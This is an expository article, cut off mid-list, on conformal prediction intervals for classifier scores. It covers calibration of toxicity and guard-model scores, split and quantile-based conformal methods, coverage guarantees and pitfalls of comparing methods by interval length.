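# Conformal prediction intervals for classifier scores and the decision to abstain

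## The classifier, its score and the idea of coverage

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that puts a range of plausible outcomes around a model's prediction. It measures how far the model's predictions were off on past cases with known outcomes, then makes the range for a new case wide enough to allow for errors of that size. The user chooses how often the range may fail to contain the true outcome. If the user accepts one failure in ten, the ranges contain the true outcome at least nine times in ten on average. This holds for any model, good or bad, provided that the past cases and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order, an assumption called exchangeability. Researchers have applied the method to problems including drug discovery, cancer diagnosis and malware detection.

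Many of the models in such work are classifiers, which sort cases into classes, such as malignant or benign for a tumour and harmful or harmless for a message. Most classifiers output a score f(x) for each case x, usually a number between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. For example, messages that score at or above the threshold are flagged, and the rest pass.

The operator chooses the threshold, and conventions differ. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), which ran several toxicity classifiers over online comments, gives the usual threshold as 0.6 for Detoxify, an open-source classifier, and 0.5 for another classifier that shares some of its training data. It also tries setting the thresholds so that each classifier flags the same share of comments as the reference labels do. A flagged item can score below 0.5. In the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation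 values*, a user of OpenAI's moderation service reports that it flagged an image for violence at a score of 0.35.

### Why 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance

A score between 0 and 1 can be read as a probability only if the model is calibrated, meaning that 90% of all messages that score 0.9 are harmful, 20% of those that score 0.2, and likewise for every other score. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives this condition as P(Y = 1 | f(X)) = f(X), where Y = 1 stands for the label "yes". Ordinary use of a classifier does not enforce calibration, because thresholding depends only on the ranking of the scores. If an engineer squares every score, so that 0.9 becomes 0.81, and squares the threshold too, every decision stays the same. But the old and new scores cannot both be calibrated unless every score is 0 or 1.

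Researchers usually summarise the mismatch as the expected calibration error, the average gap between the score and the observed frequency among cases with similar scores. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) measured it for eight models on WildGuardMix, a content moderation test set, and found values from 0.034 to 0.189. Two of the models rank messages about equally well. The chance that a random harmful message outscores a random harmless one is 0.934 for one and 0.946 for the other, a difference within the margin of error. But their calibration errors, 0.119 and 0.042, differ by much more than the margin of error.

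Classifiers are often overconfident. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) examined guard models, which are language models that screen the traffic of another model. Several of them made most of their predictions with a confidence between 90% and 100%, and even the better ones had average calibration errors above 10%. The confidence of an accurate guard can still be unreliable. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are among the most accurate guards, but their confidence is less reliable than that of a competitor whose average calibration error is still 0.0875.

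*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an extreme case. A guard that reasons in text before its verdict put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, which leaves an operator almost no room to adjust the threshold. With false alarms held to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful content it catches. A guard that outputs only a label had a calibration error of 4.3%, and rescaling its scores with a single fitted number cut this to 1.5%.

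However, calibration alone does not make a classifier useful. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a model that gives every case the same score, the overall frequency of "yes", is perfectly calibrated. But that score is useless for telling one message from another.

Vendors' descriptions of their scores can be misread. OpenAI's current moderation guide calls each score the model's "confidence" that the input belongs to a category, and advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy. An earlier version of the documentation, which a user quotes in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, stated more directly that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities."

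### Three targets for one score

Suppose a model reads messages and gives each a score for harm from 0 to 1. A panel of reviewers later reads the same messages. Each reviewer rates the severity of the harm, also from 0 to 1, and the panel votes on whether the message breaks the rules. One message scores 0.9. There are at least three things with which to compare that number:

- the panel's mean severity rating, which is a number, say 0.6;
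- the panel's verdict, which is "yes" or "no", coded as 1 or 0;
- the label probability, meaning the chance of a "yes" verdict given everything known about the message, say 0.8.

People can observe the rating and the verdict but not the label probability, because each message gets only one verdict.

The severity of a text can easily differ from the probability that it is toxic. Raters may all agree that a crude insult is toxic but consider it mild. They may disagree about a veiled threat that would be grave if real. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* documentation describes a filter that reports probability and severity as separate scores, each from 0 to 1, and notes that either can be high while the other is low. *SGM* (2025), a paper on making multimodal models less toxic, mixes up the two when it describes the score from Google's Perspective service as "toxicity severity". Perspective's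 developers defined the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive a comment as toxic. A classifier's score can also be a poor measure of severity. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) found that Detoxify gives a wide range of toxic texts nearly the same score, just below 1, so the top of its scale does not distinguish the most severe texts from less severe ones.

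The meaning of an interval, such as the one from 0.7 to 1 around the score of 0.9, depends on the target. If the target is the mean severity rating, the interval predicts the number the panel will produce, and the rating of 0.6 falls outside it. If the target is the verdict, which can only be 0 or 1, the interval amounts to the answer "yes" because it contains 1 and excludes 0, and its exact lower end adds no information. If the target is the label probability, the interval means that the chance of a "yes" is between 70% and 100%. Most readers would probably interpret it this way, but no single verdict can confirm or refute that claim.

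Statisticians make the same distinction for numerical outcomes. Angelopoulos and colleagues separate the outcome, which is noisy, from the average outcome among cases with the same features, which is fixed but unseen. For a label coded 1 or 0, that average is the label probability. A method can produce valid intervals for the outcome without producing informative ones for the average.

### Coverage and the words around it

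Standard conformal prediction gives an interval for an outcome that someone will eventually observe, such as the panel's mean rating. It needs a calibration set of cases with known outcomes that the developers kept out of training, for instance 1,000 messages that the panel has already rated. For each case, the method computes a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the outcome fits the prediction. The simplest choice is the absolute error |y − f(x)|, so a message with a model score of 0.9 and a rating of 0.6 has a nonconformity score of 0.3. The nonconformity score differs from the model's score, which depends on the message alone. One of the larger nonconformity scores in the calibration set then determines the interval's width.

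The error level, α, is the share of misses the user allows. Coverage is the probability that the interval contains its target, and the guarantee is that coverage is at least 1 − α:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where C(X) is the interval for a new case X and Y is its outcome. With α = 0.1, coverage is at least 90%.

This probability is an average over all kinds of new cases and over the calibration sets that the developers might have collected. Coverage of 90% overall can therefore mean 98% for one half of the messages and 82% for the other. Coverage also varies from one calibration set to another of the same size. At the 90% level, its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points with 100 calibration cases and about 1 point with 1,000, calculated from the formulas that Angelopoulos and colleagues give for independent cases without ties.

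Exchangeability means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If someone shuffled the new message in among the 1,000 old ones, nothing in the data would show which was new. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a fixed set. Exchangeable cases can also be dependent. In an example from the textbook, two yes/no outcomes disagree three times in four, so each carries information about the other, but swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. In a moderation system, exchangeability can fail when senders change their wording or the provider replaces the model. OpenAI warns that developers may need to recalibrate policies that rely on its moderation model's scores when it upgrades the model.

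"Calibration" has more than one meaning in this literature. In conformal prediction, the calibration set determines the width of the interval and leaves a score of 0.9 unchanged. Calibrating a probability changes the score itself: if 70% of the messages that score about 0.9 get a "yes", the procedure replaces 0.9 with 0.7. Both procedures need held-out cases with known outcomes, and Angelopoulos and colleagues call those cases the calibration set in both settings. The overlap goes back to at least 2002, when Vladimir Vovk, one of the inventors of conformal prediction, wrote "On-line confidence machines are well-calibrated" (in the archive *Conformal prediction (old series of working papers)*). The "confidence machines" in the title are conformal predictors, and "well-calibrated" describes their error guarantee.

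In work on abstention, where a model declines to answer some cases and hands them to a person or another procedure, "coverage" often has a different meaning, the share of cases that the model does answer. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), on extracting facts from police crash reports, defines coverage this way, relative to an acceptance threshold. Acceptance rate is a clearer name for that share, since an interval method can have 90% coverage whether the model that uses it answers every case or one in fifty. The acceptance rate can also be low when a model performs well on the cases it accepts. *UniGuard* (2026) tested a guard that decides only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise defers. A version without the paper's calibration training scored well on the cases it accepted, but it accepted a much smaller fraction of all cases.

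### Origins

The idea came out of Royal Holloway, University of London. In his 1996 inaugural lecture, republished with new remarks in *Machine Learning* (Gammerman, 2025), Alexander Gammerman complained that an ordinary classifier gives a black-and-white picture, with no grey for doubtful cases. As a remedy, he proposed transduction, which means reasoning directly from particular past cases to a particular new one without first forming a general rule.

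Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik turned this into a method for yes/no classification in *Learning by Transduction* (1998). They used a support-vector machine, a classifier whose boundary between two classes depends only on a few critical cases, the support vectors. Their method adds the new case to the training data twice, once labelled "yes" and once labelled "no", and fits the machine each time. Suppose the new case becomes a support vector when it is labelled "no", and only 5% of the cases in that fit are support vectors. If "no" is right, the new case had a one-in-twenty chance of being a support vector, because every case was equally likely to be one. The method therefore predicts "yes" with 95% confidence.

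Gammerman and colleagues proved that, for any ε, the probability of an error made with confidence of at least 1 − ε is no more than ε. This bound applies to all cases together, so if only a tenth of the predictions reach 95% confidence, half of those could be wrong without violating it. In a test on telling handwritten 2s from 7s, with 800 training examples and 100 test examples, the method made five errors and left one case undecided, while the standard machine made one error. They concluded that getting the best confidence values partly conflicts with making the fewest mistakes, and then attached their confidence values to the standard machine's predictions.

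This method was slow because every new case required computation from scratch. Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues, in *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* (2002), solved this by splitting the data. They trained the model once, on a "proper training set", and measured its errors once, on a separate calibration set. They predicted numbers and used the absolute error as their "strangeness measure". They tested the method on the Boston housing data, using 100 random splits with 382 homes for training, 99 for calibration and 25 for testing. Intervals at the 90% level contained the true price in 93.6% to 97.7% of cases, depending on the variant of the model. The median interval was almost 10,000 dollars wide, for prices between 5,000 and 50,000 dollars. At the 99% level, the median width rose to between 15,000 and 29,000 dollars. Most current applications descend from this split version.

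### What "distribution-free" promises

Researchers call the guarantee distribution-free because it holds whatever distribution the data come from. Nobody has to assume that the data follow a bell curve or that similar cases have similar outcomes. The guarantee also holds however bad the model is, and it is exact for small calibration sets as well as large ones. But Angelopoulos and colleagues note that a poor fit makes the prediction set large, potentially infinite. In the moderation example, a worthless model might produce the interval from 0 to 1 for every message, which always contains the rating but is useless to the moderators.

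The guarantee still assumes exchangeability, which is a substantial assumption because no amount of calibration data makes up for new cases of a different kind. The developers must also leave the calibration set alone until the model is final. In an exercise in the textbook, an analyst builds intervals from two models and keeps those from the model with the smaller error on the calibration set. Each model's intervals have the guarantee on their own, but the intervals the analyst selects do not, because the same cases were used both to pick the model and to measure its errors.

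## Building an interval around a single number

Split conformal prediction is easiest to follow when the target is an observed number, such as the panel's mean severity rating for a message. Given a finished model f, n rated calibration messages and an error level α, the procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the model. Nobody retrains or adjusts it from here on.
2. For each calibration message, compute the absolute error |y − f(x)|, where y is the panel's rating.
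3. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest and take the one at rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Call this error q.
4. For each new message x, report the interval f(x) ± q, which runs from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

Suppose the panel has rated 19 calibration messages and the developers choose α = 0.1. The sorted errors are:

0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15, 0.17, 0.19, 0.22, 0.26, **0.31**, 0.45

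The rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the 18th smallest error, 0.31. A new message that scores 0.5 gets the interval 0.19 to 0.81. A message that scores 0.9 gets 0.59 to 1.21, and the developers can cut the upper end to 1 because no rating is higher. If the panel later rates this message 0.6, the rating falls inside the interval.

The size of the largest error does not affect q here. If it were 0.95 instead of 0.45, q would still be 0.31. The guarantee limits how often the interval misses the rating, but not how large the misses are.

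A calibration set can be too small for the chosen error level. With 19 errors and α = 0.05, the rank is 19 and q is the largest error. With α = 0.01, the rank is 20, and there is no 20th error. The method then returns an infinite interval, which for a rating means the whole scale from 0 to 1. A finite q requires at least 9 calibration cases for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

### Why the interval has the promised coverage

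The proof uses only the rank of the new message's error. Nobody can compute this error until the panel has rated the message, but the probability of each rank is known in advance. The model is fixed and the 20 messages are exchangeable, so their errors are exchangeable too. If no two errors are equal, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, and the chance that its rank is 18 or lower is 18/20, or 90%.

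The value q is the 18th smallest of the 19 calibration errors, which don't include the new one. If the new error is smaller than q, at most 17 calibration errors lie below it, so its rank among all 20 errors is at most 18. If it is larger than q, at least 18 calibration errors lie below it, so its rank is 19 or 20. The interval therefore contains the new rating exactly when the new error's rank is at most 18, which happens 90% of the time.

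For any n and α, as long as k is no larger than n, the same argument gives

P(Y ∈ C(X)) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Rounding up adds less than one rank, so without ties between errors, coverage exceeds 1 − α by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise coverage, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the excess is then at most 1/(n + 1) plus the probability that the new error ties with a calibration error. Ties are rare when ratings and scores vary continuously, but when both take only a few values, ties are common and coverage can be well above the level the user chose.

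The formula uses n + 1 because the new case is one of the cases in the ranking. Suppose a developer has ten calibration errors and takes the ninth smallest because 90% of the errors are no larger. A new error has eleven possible ranks, and the interval covers it in only nine of them, so the coverage is 9/11, or 82%. The formula gives rank ⌈11 × 0.9⌉ = 10 and coverage of 10/11, or 91%. The correction matters less as n grows.

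Testing every possible rating in turn gives the same interval. For a candidate rating y, the test takes the number of calibration errors at least as large as |y − f(x)|, adds 1 for the new message and divides by n + 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the result the conformal p-value, and the interval contains every candidate whose p-value exceeds α. For the message that scores 0.9, a rating of 0.6 would mean an error of 0.3. Two of the 19 calibration errors are at least that large, so the p-value is 3/20 = 0.15, and 0.6 is in the interval. A rating of 0.5 would mean an error of 0.4. Only one calibration error is at least that large, so the p-value is 2/20 = 0.1, which does not exceed α, and 0.5 is outside the interval.

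### How coverage varies with the calibration sample

The guarantee averages over possible calibration sets, but the developers draw only one and use its q for every later message. Coverage is then the share of future errors no larger than this q, and this share may be above or below 90%.

When cases are independent and their errors have no ties, the share of future cases that the interval covers follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, where n is the number of calibration errors and the k-th smallest of them sets the interval's width. This is because each calibration error corresponds to a proportion, the fraction of all possible future errors that are no larger than it. Whatever the distribution of the errors, these n proportions are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the interval's coverage is the k-th smallest of them.

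For 19 calibration cases and α = 0.1, coverage follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. About 42% of calibration samples lead to coverage below 90%, about 20% to coverage below 85% and about 8% to coverage below 80%. With 1,000 cases the distribution is Beta(901, 100), the standard deviation is about 1 point, and coverage below 85% practically never occurs. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the standard guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution. The frequency of calibration samples that lead to low coverage depends on its lower tail.

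Developers can guard against an unlucky sample by choosing a higher rank. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a version in which the user sets a limit, δ, on the probability that coverage falls below 1 − α. With 1,000 cases, α = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the rank rises from 901 to about 916. With 19 cases no rank is high enough, because even if q is the largest of the 19 errors, coverage falls below 90% with probability 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5%. The developers would need at least 29 cases to meet the 5% limit.

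Small calibration sets are common in engineering. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, consider surrogate models, which are fast substitutes for expensive simulations. An aircraft designer may want to know the model's error in one region of the airframe, where only a few simulations exist. A guarantee about average coverage is of little help, because the one predictor in use can have far lower coverage. The paper proposes a guarantee about the coverage of that single predictor. It agrees with the standard guarantee for large calibration sets and remains informative for small ones.

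Chance also affects the coverage that developers measure on test cases. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) distinguishes variation in a predictor's true coverage, which comes from the calibration set, from measurement noise, which comes from the test set. With 19 calibration messages and 100 test messages, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a developer who measures 83% has no good reason to suspect a fault in the method. Making coverage itself more predictable would require a larger calibration set, because a larger test set would only measure this predictor's coverage more accurately.

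The Beta distribution requires independent cases, whereas the average guarantee requires only exchangeability. Clustered data can violate both conditions. Suppose the 1,000 calibration messages come from only 20 senders, each with a distinctive style that the model handles well or badly. The errors then vary about as much as they would with far fewer independent messages. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) shows that neither the Beta distribution nor the rank guarantee follows in general for such data, so both the average coverage and its spread may change.

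### The cost of splitting the data

The developers can't train the model on the rated messages they set aside for calibration. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) analyses this trade-off. More training cases reduce the model's errors, while more calibration cases bring coverage closer to the chosen level.

Full conformal prediction avoids splitting the data by adapting the 1998 method for yes/no labels to numbers. It refits the model with each candidate rating for the new message and keeps the candidate if its error ranks low enough among all the errors. This uses all the data for both fitting and calibration, but requires one fit per candidate.

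*Conformalized Regression for Continuous Bounded Outcomes* (Wu, Leisen and Rubio, 2025) compares split and full conformal prediction on simulated outcomes between 0 and 1. With 50 cases, the average interval width for one model was 0.64 under the split version and 0.49 under the full version. With 1,000 cases, the widths were 0.435 and 0.432. Splitting therefore widens the intervals noticeably only when data are scarce.

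Their simulation also shows the effect of rounding the rank up. With 50 cases and a target of 90%, the split intervals covered between 92.3% and 92.9% of outcomes, whichever model was used. If half the cases were used for calibration, as in the paper's application to real data, the rank was ⌈26 × 0.9⌉ = 24, and the formula gives coverage of 24/26, or 92.3%.

### Intervals whose width varies with the case

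The interval f(x) ± q has the same width for every message, which is a poor fit when some messages are harder to rate than others. For example, reviewers may agree closely about plain insults but disagree widely about sarcasm. A single q then makes the intervals too wide for the insults and too narrow for the sarcastic messages, even though coverage over all messages is 90%.

One remedy is to divide each error by an estimate of how difficult the case is. The developers train a second model, σ(x), to predict the typical size of the error for a message like x. The nonconformity score becomes

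|y − f(x)| / σ(x),

and q is again the value at rank k among the calibration cases. A new rating y belongs to the interval if its nonconformity score is at most q, so the interval is f(x) ± q·σ(x). If q is 1.8, a message with an estimated difficulty of 0.05 gets an interval of ±0.09, and one with an estimated difficulty of 0.2 gets ±0.36. The 2002 paper that introduced split conformal prediction already contained this variant. The rank argument applies unchanged, because it works for any nonconformity score that the developers fix before they look at the calibration set. If σ(x) is a bad estimate, overall coverage is still 90%, but the widths are misleading.

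These intervals are still symmetric around the model's score. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) removes this restriction. It starts from quantile regression, in which a model predicts a chosen quantile of the outcome instead of its mean. For 90% intervals, the developers train one model to predict the 5% quantile, lo(x), and another to predict the 95% quantile, hi(x). If both models were perfect, the rating would fall between their predictions 90% of the time for every kind of message.

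Training a model to predict a quantile requires only a different loss function, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains. For the quantile τ, the pinball loss of a prediction p is

τ(y − p) if y is above p, and (1 − τ)(p − y) otherwise.

With τ = 0.95, the loss is 0.95 per unit of error when the prediction is too low and 0.05 per unit when it is too high. Raising the prediction slightly reduces the loss at a rate of 0.95 when the outcome lies above it and increases the loss at a rate of 0.05 when the outcome lies below. These effects balance when 5% of outcomes lie above the prediction, which makes it the 95% quantile. With τ = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error, and the model estimates the median.

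Estimated quantiles can be badly wrong, and quantile regression alone gives no guarantee for a finite amount of data. Romano and colleagues found that intervals from neural networks could cover far fewer outcomes than intended, while those from random forests were often too wide. Their method corrects both faults with the calibration set. The nonconformity score is

E = max{lo(x) − y, y − hi(x)}.

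This is the distance from the rating to the nearer end of the interval, with a positive sign if the rating is outside and a negative sign if it is inside. Suppose lo(x) = 0.5 and hi(x) = 0.8. A rating of 0.9 gives E = 0.1, and a rating of 0.6 gives E = −0.1. As before, q is the value at rank k, and the final interval is

[lo(x) − q, hi(x) + q].

Every interval widens if the original intervals cover too few calibration ratings (q is positive) and narrows if they cover too many (q is negative). For example, an original interval of 0.50 to 0.80 becomes 0.46 to 0.84 with q = 0.04, and 0.53 to 0.77 with q = −0.03.

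In a simulated example with outliers and noise that varied strongly from case to case, Romano and colleagues built 90% intervals in three ways. The fixed-width intervals had a length of 2.91, the scaled ones averaged 2.86, and those from their new method, conformalized quantile regression, averaged 1.99. All three methods covered between 91% and 92% of the test outcomes. The new method also gave shorter intervals overall in their experiments on eleven real datasets.

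One variant corrects the two ends of the interval separately, each with its own error level. This is useful if one kind of miss is more harmful than the other. A moderator may worry more about messages that turn out worse than the predicted range than about messages that turn out milder. The developers could then allow 2% of ratings to fall above the interval and 8% below it.

Besides the classifier's score, conformalized quantile regression needs two quantile models trained on rated messages that are not in the calibration set. If the message texts are unavailable, the models can use the score f(x) as their only input and learn, for example, that ratings vary more around a score of 0.5 than around 0.05. But two messages with the same score would then get the same interval. The correction q is also the same for all messages, so coverage for a particular kind of message can still differ from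 90%.

### Scores and ratings between 0 and 1

The severity rating and the model's score both lie between 0 and 1, but f(x) ± q can extend beyond these limits. Cutting off the part outside them, as in the first example, does not change coverage because no rating can fall there. However, the cut makes intervals near the ends of the scale asymmetric, with no basis in the data. For example, an interval from 0.59 to 1 extends 0.31 below the score of 0.9 but only 0.1 above it.

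Wu and colleagues argue against starting from symmetric intervals when outcomes are bounded. An outcome between 0 and 1 with mean μ has a variance of at most μ(1 − μ), so its standard deviation can reach 0.5 when the mean is 0.5, but only about 0.22 when the mean is 0.95. Outcomes with a mean near 1 must also be skewed if they vary much, because they can fall far below the mean but rise only slightly above it. Dividing the error by an estimated standard deviation accounts for the smaller spread but not for the skew.

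Their solution uses a model that predicts a whole distribution for each case. An example is beta regression, which describes the outcome with a beta distribution whose mean, and possibly spread, depends on the features of the case. Let F(y) be the probability that the fitted distribution assigns to outcomes of y or less. The nonconformity score, which they call the quantile residual, is

r = |Φ⁻¹(F(y))|,

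where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An outcome at the median of its predicted distribution has r = 0, and an outcome at the 5% or the 95% point has r = 1.645. The measure therefore records how far into the tail an outcome falls, whatever the shape of the distribution. With q as the value at rank k, the interval runs from F⁻¹(Φ(−q)) to F⁻¹(Φ(q)).

For example, suppose the model predicts a Beta(9, 1) distribution for a message, with a mean of 0.9. If the model is accurate, q is close to 1.645 and the interval runs from the 5% point to the 95% point of this distribution, or from 0.72 to 0.99. It extends 0.18 below the mean and 0.09 above it, and it stays within the scale without clipping. If the model is overconfident, more calibration outcomes fall far into the tails, so q is larger and the interval covers more of the predicted distribution.

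A simpler alternative is to transform the outcomes first. The logit function, log(y/(1 − y)), maps values between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. The developers build an ordinary interval on the logit scale and convert its ends back. If q is 1 on the logit scale, a prediction of 0.5 has an interval from 0.27 to 0.73, and a prediction of 0.9 has one from 0.77 to 0.96.

The quantile residual reportedly improves the shape of the intervals but makes little difference to their length. In simulations with beta-distributed outcomes and 1,000 cases, split conformal intervals had an average length of 0.469 with the quantile residual and 0.462 with the clipped symmetric version. Wu and colleagues also predicted the body fat of 183 young women from measurements such as waist and neck circumference. The quantile residual gave the narrowest intervals under full conformal prediction (0.129, against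 0.130 for the clipped version), but the clipped version gave narrower ones under split conformal prediction (0.132 against 0.136). The test set had only about 20 women, and each conformal model's intervals missed one of them, for a coverage of 95%.

Neither experiment tests the method near 0 and 1, where it should help most. In the simulations with beta-distributed outcomes, the researchers kept the predicted means away from 0 and 1, and the body fat values ranged from 7% to 38%. Severity ratings would be a harder test, because most messages are harmless and many would have a rating of exactly 0. The beta and logit models assume outcomes strictly between 0 and 1. A rating of exactly 0 has F(y) = 0, so its quantile residual is infinite. If more than a tenth of the calibration ratings are 0, a 90% interval covers the whole scale for every message. Wu and colleagues list outcomes of exactly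 0 or 1 as future work.

### Wider intervals where data are scarce

A model can be uncertain about a case because the outcome is inherently noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) or because it has seen few similar cases (epistemic uncertainty). Reviewers' disagreement about sarcasm is aleatoric, and more training data would not remove it. Uncertainty about a message in a language that barely appears in the training data is epistemic. The quantile models in conformalized quantile regression mostly capture aleatoric uncertainty, so they may extrapolate to a narrow interval for the unfamiliar language.

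*CREDO* (Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues, 2026) widens intervals for unfamiliar cases. It starts from a Bayesian model, which gives a collection of plausible versions instead of a single fitted one. In the paper's experiments, this model is a neural network that predicts quantiles. For a new case, each version gives a lower and an upper quantile. CREDO discards the most extreme values and forms an envelope from the lowest remaining lower quantile to the highest remaining upper quantile. The versions tend to disagree more where training data are scarce, so the envelope is wider there.

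The envelope alone does not guarantee coverage, so CREDO adjusts it in the same way as the pair lo(x) and hi(x) above. It measures how far each calibration outcome lies outside the envelope, takes the value q at rank k, and moves both ends by q. The rank argument then gives coverage of at least 1 − α over all cases.

Some Bayesian models are overconfident even far from their training data, so an adaptive variant directly measures how scarce the training data are near a new case. It computes the distance from the new case to its k-th nearest neighbour in the training set, where k is now a number of neighbours, and compares this with the same distances for the training cases. If the distance is unusually large, the variant discards fewer extreme values, which widens the envelope. This works only if distance between cases is meaningful, so complex inputs such as text need a good numerical representation.

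CREDO also divides the width of each interval into three parts. Suppose the plausible versions of the model give intervals with an average width of 0.20, the envelope has a width of 0.32 and q is 0.03. The final width is 0.38. Noise accounts for 0.20 of this, disagreement between versions for 0.12 and the conformal correction for 0.06. A moderator could use these parts to distinguish messages that reviewers would disagree about from messages that are unfamiliar to the model. However, the division depends on the Bayesian model, and the coverage guarantee does not extend to the separate parts.

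Cabezas and colleagues tested CREDO on 12 datasets, with 30 random splits of each, and it reached the 90% coverage target on all of them. To check whether it gave wider intervals to unusual cases, they divided the average interval length for unusual test cases by the average for typical ones. On a dataset about the strength of concrete, this ratio was 1.15 for CREDO's adaptive variant and 0.83 for conformalized quantile regression, whose intervals were on average shorter for unusual cases. The adaptive variant had the higher ratio on nine of the 12 datasets and a slightly lower one on the other three, which concern electricity, medical spending and superconductors. The largest gains were on small datasets, where a lack of similar cases should matter most.

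They also compared the methods on the interval score, where lower is better. In its standard form, the score is the interval's length plus, if the outcome falls outside, 2/α times the distance between the outcome and the interval. The adaptive variant was best or statistically tied for best on nine datasets. On data from a power plant, it scored 17.65, clearly worse than the 15.30 for conformalized quantile regression.

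### How shorter intervals can be less informative

Among interval methods that reach the target coverage, researchers usually prefer the one with the shortest average length. Min, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction*, show that a useless method can win this comparison. In their example, 60% of patients recover from a treatment within four years and 80% within five. One doctor, Alice, gives every patient the interval from zero to four years. Another, Bob, picks three quarters of the patients at random and gives them zero to five years. He tells the rest that they will recover immediately, which is an interval of zero length. Both doctors' intervals cover 60% of patients (for Bob, 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6), but Bob's have an average length of 3.75 years, shorter than Alice's four.

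The general version, called the Prejudicial Trick, works with any conformal method. For each new case, it returns an interval of zero length with probability 1 − p. Otherwise it runs the ordinary method at the higher coverage level (1 − α)/p. Overall coverage is at least p × (1 − α)/p = 1 − α, the required level. With α = 0.1 and p = 0.96, 4% of messages get only the score, and the other 96% get an interval with 93.75% coverage.

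Whether this shortens the average depends on how quickly length grows with coverage. Let G(u) be the average length of the ordinary intervals at coverage level u. The trick has an average length of p × G(u) with u = (1 − α)/p, which equals (1 − α) × G(u)/u. It therefore gives a shorter average than the ordinary method exactly when the length per unit of coverage, G(u)/u, is less than G(1 − α)/(1 − α). In the doctors' example, the length per unit of coverage falls from 4/0.6 = 6.67 to 5/0.8 = 6.25, so Bob's intervals are shorter on average.

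The trick doesn't shorten the average interval when errors follow a normal distribution. A 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations long and a 95% interval is 3.92, so the length per unit of coverage rises from 3.66 to 4.13. Mixing 95% intervals with zero-length intervals to get 90% coverage would give an average length of 3.71, which is longer than the ordinary 3.29.

The trick succeeds when many errors have nearly the same size, for example because the model is consistently wrong by about the same amount. An interval must then be wide to reach 90% coverage, but raising coverage by a few more points adds little length. Min and colleagues created this situation on ten real datasets by adding a constant of 5, 10 or 20 to the outcomes, and the trick shortened the intervals on nine of them. On bicycle rental data, for instance, the average length fell from 20.46 to 19.59 while coverage stayed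 at 90%. The constant there was 10, so nearly all of the original length came from the artificial bias, which a developer could remove by recentring the predictions. The experiments show that the trick can work on real data, but they are weak evidence about how often it would shorten intervals for ordinary models.

Ordinary methods can unintentionally produce a milder form of the trick. When errors are scaled by a difficulty estimate σ(x), the interval is f(x) ± q·σ(x), so an estimate near zero gives an interval of almost no length. If σ(x) comes from a neural network, its training is partly random, and a retrained network may give the near-zero estimates to different messages. Min and colleagues prove that the trick is an extreme case of this method, in which σ(x) randomly takes one of two values, one of them close to zero. Developers who retrain σ(x) several times and report the run with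 the shortest intervals can publish shorter intervals without learning anything about the messages.

As a check, they propose a measure called interval stability, which is the variance of the interval's length over repeated runs on the same case with the same calibration set, averaged over cases. Despite the name, higher values mean less stable intervals. On one medical spending dataset, the value was 0 for fixed-width intervals, 0.63 for intervals with a retrained difficulty estimate and 1.26 for the trick. On data about blogs, the retrained version had a higher value than the trick, 1.41 against 1.23. A high value shows that chance affects the intervals, but a gain in length could still be real.

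A low value does not prove that the intervals are good either. If the developers choose the 4% of messages by the last digits of an identification number instead of at random, the same message always gets the same interval, and the measure is zero. The intervals are still just as useless, and their average coverage and average length are the same as before if the digits are unrelated to the errors.

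The interval score is harder to game because it also counts the size of each miss. For a 60% interval, the penalty is five times the distance between the outcome and the interval. If a patient recovers after three years, Alice's interval scores 4, while Bob's prediction of immediate recovery scores 15. Developers can also sort the test cases by interval length and measure coverage separately for short and long intervals. Under the trick, zero-length intervals contain almost none of the outcomes. If short intervals contain the outcome about as often as long ones, interval length is a usable sign of how accurate the score is.

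## What an interval can cover when the answer is yes or no

Many developers have only past verdicts to calibrate against, with no severity ratings. They can still build the interval f(x) ± q by coding "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The absolute error is then 1 − f(x) if the verdict is "yes" and f(x) if it is "no". A message that scores 0.8 has an error of 0.2 if the panel finds it harmful and 0.8 if it does not. As before, q comes from the sorted calibration errors. The rank argument still applies, so the interval contains the verdict on a new message with probability at least 1 − α.

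However, a verdict can only be 0 or 1, so the guarantee depends only on which of these two numbers the interval contains. It contains 1 if f(x) + q is at least 1, and it contains 0 if f(x) − q is at most 0. The interval therefore reduces to a prediction set, which is a set of labels meant to contain the true one:

- "Yes" is in the set when f(x) is at least 1 − q.
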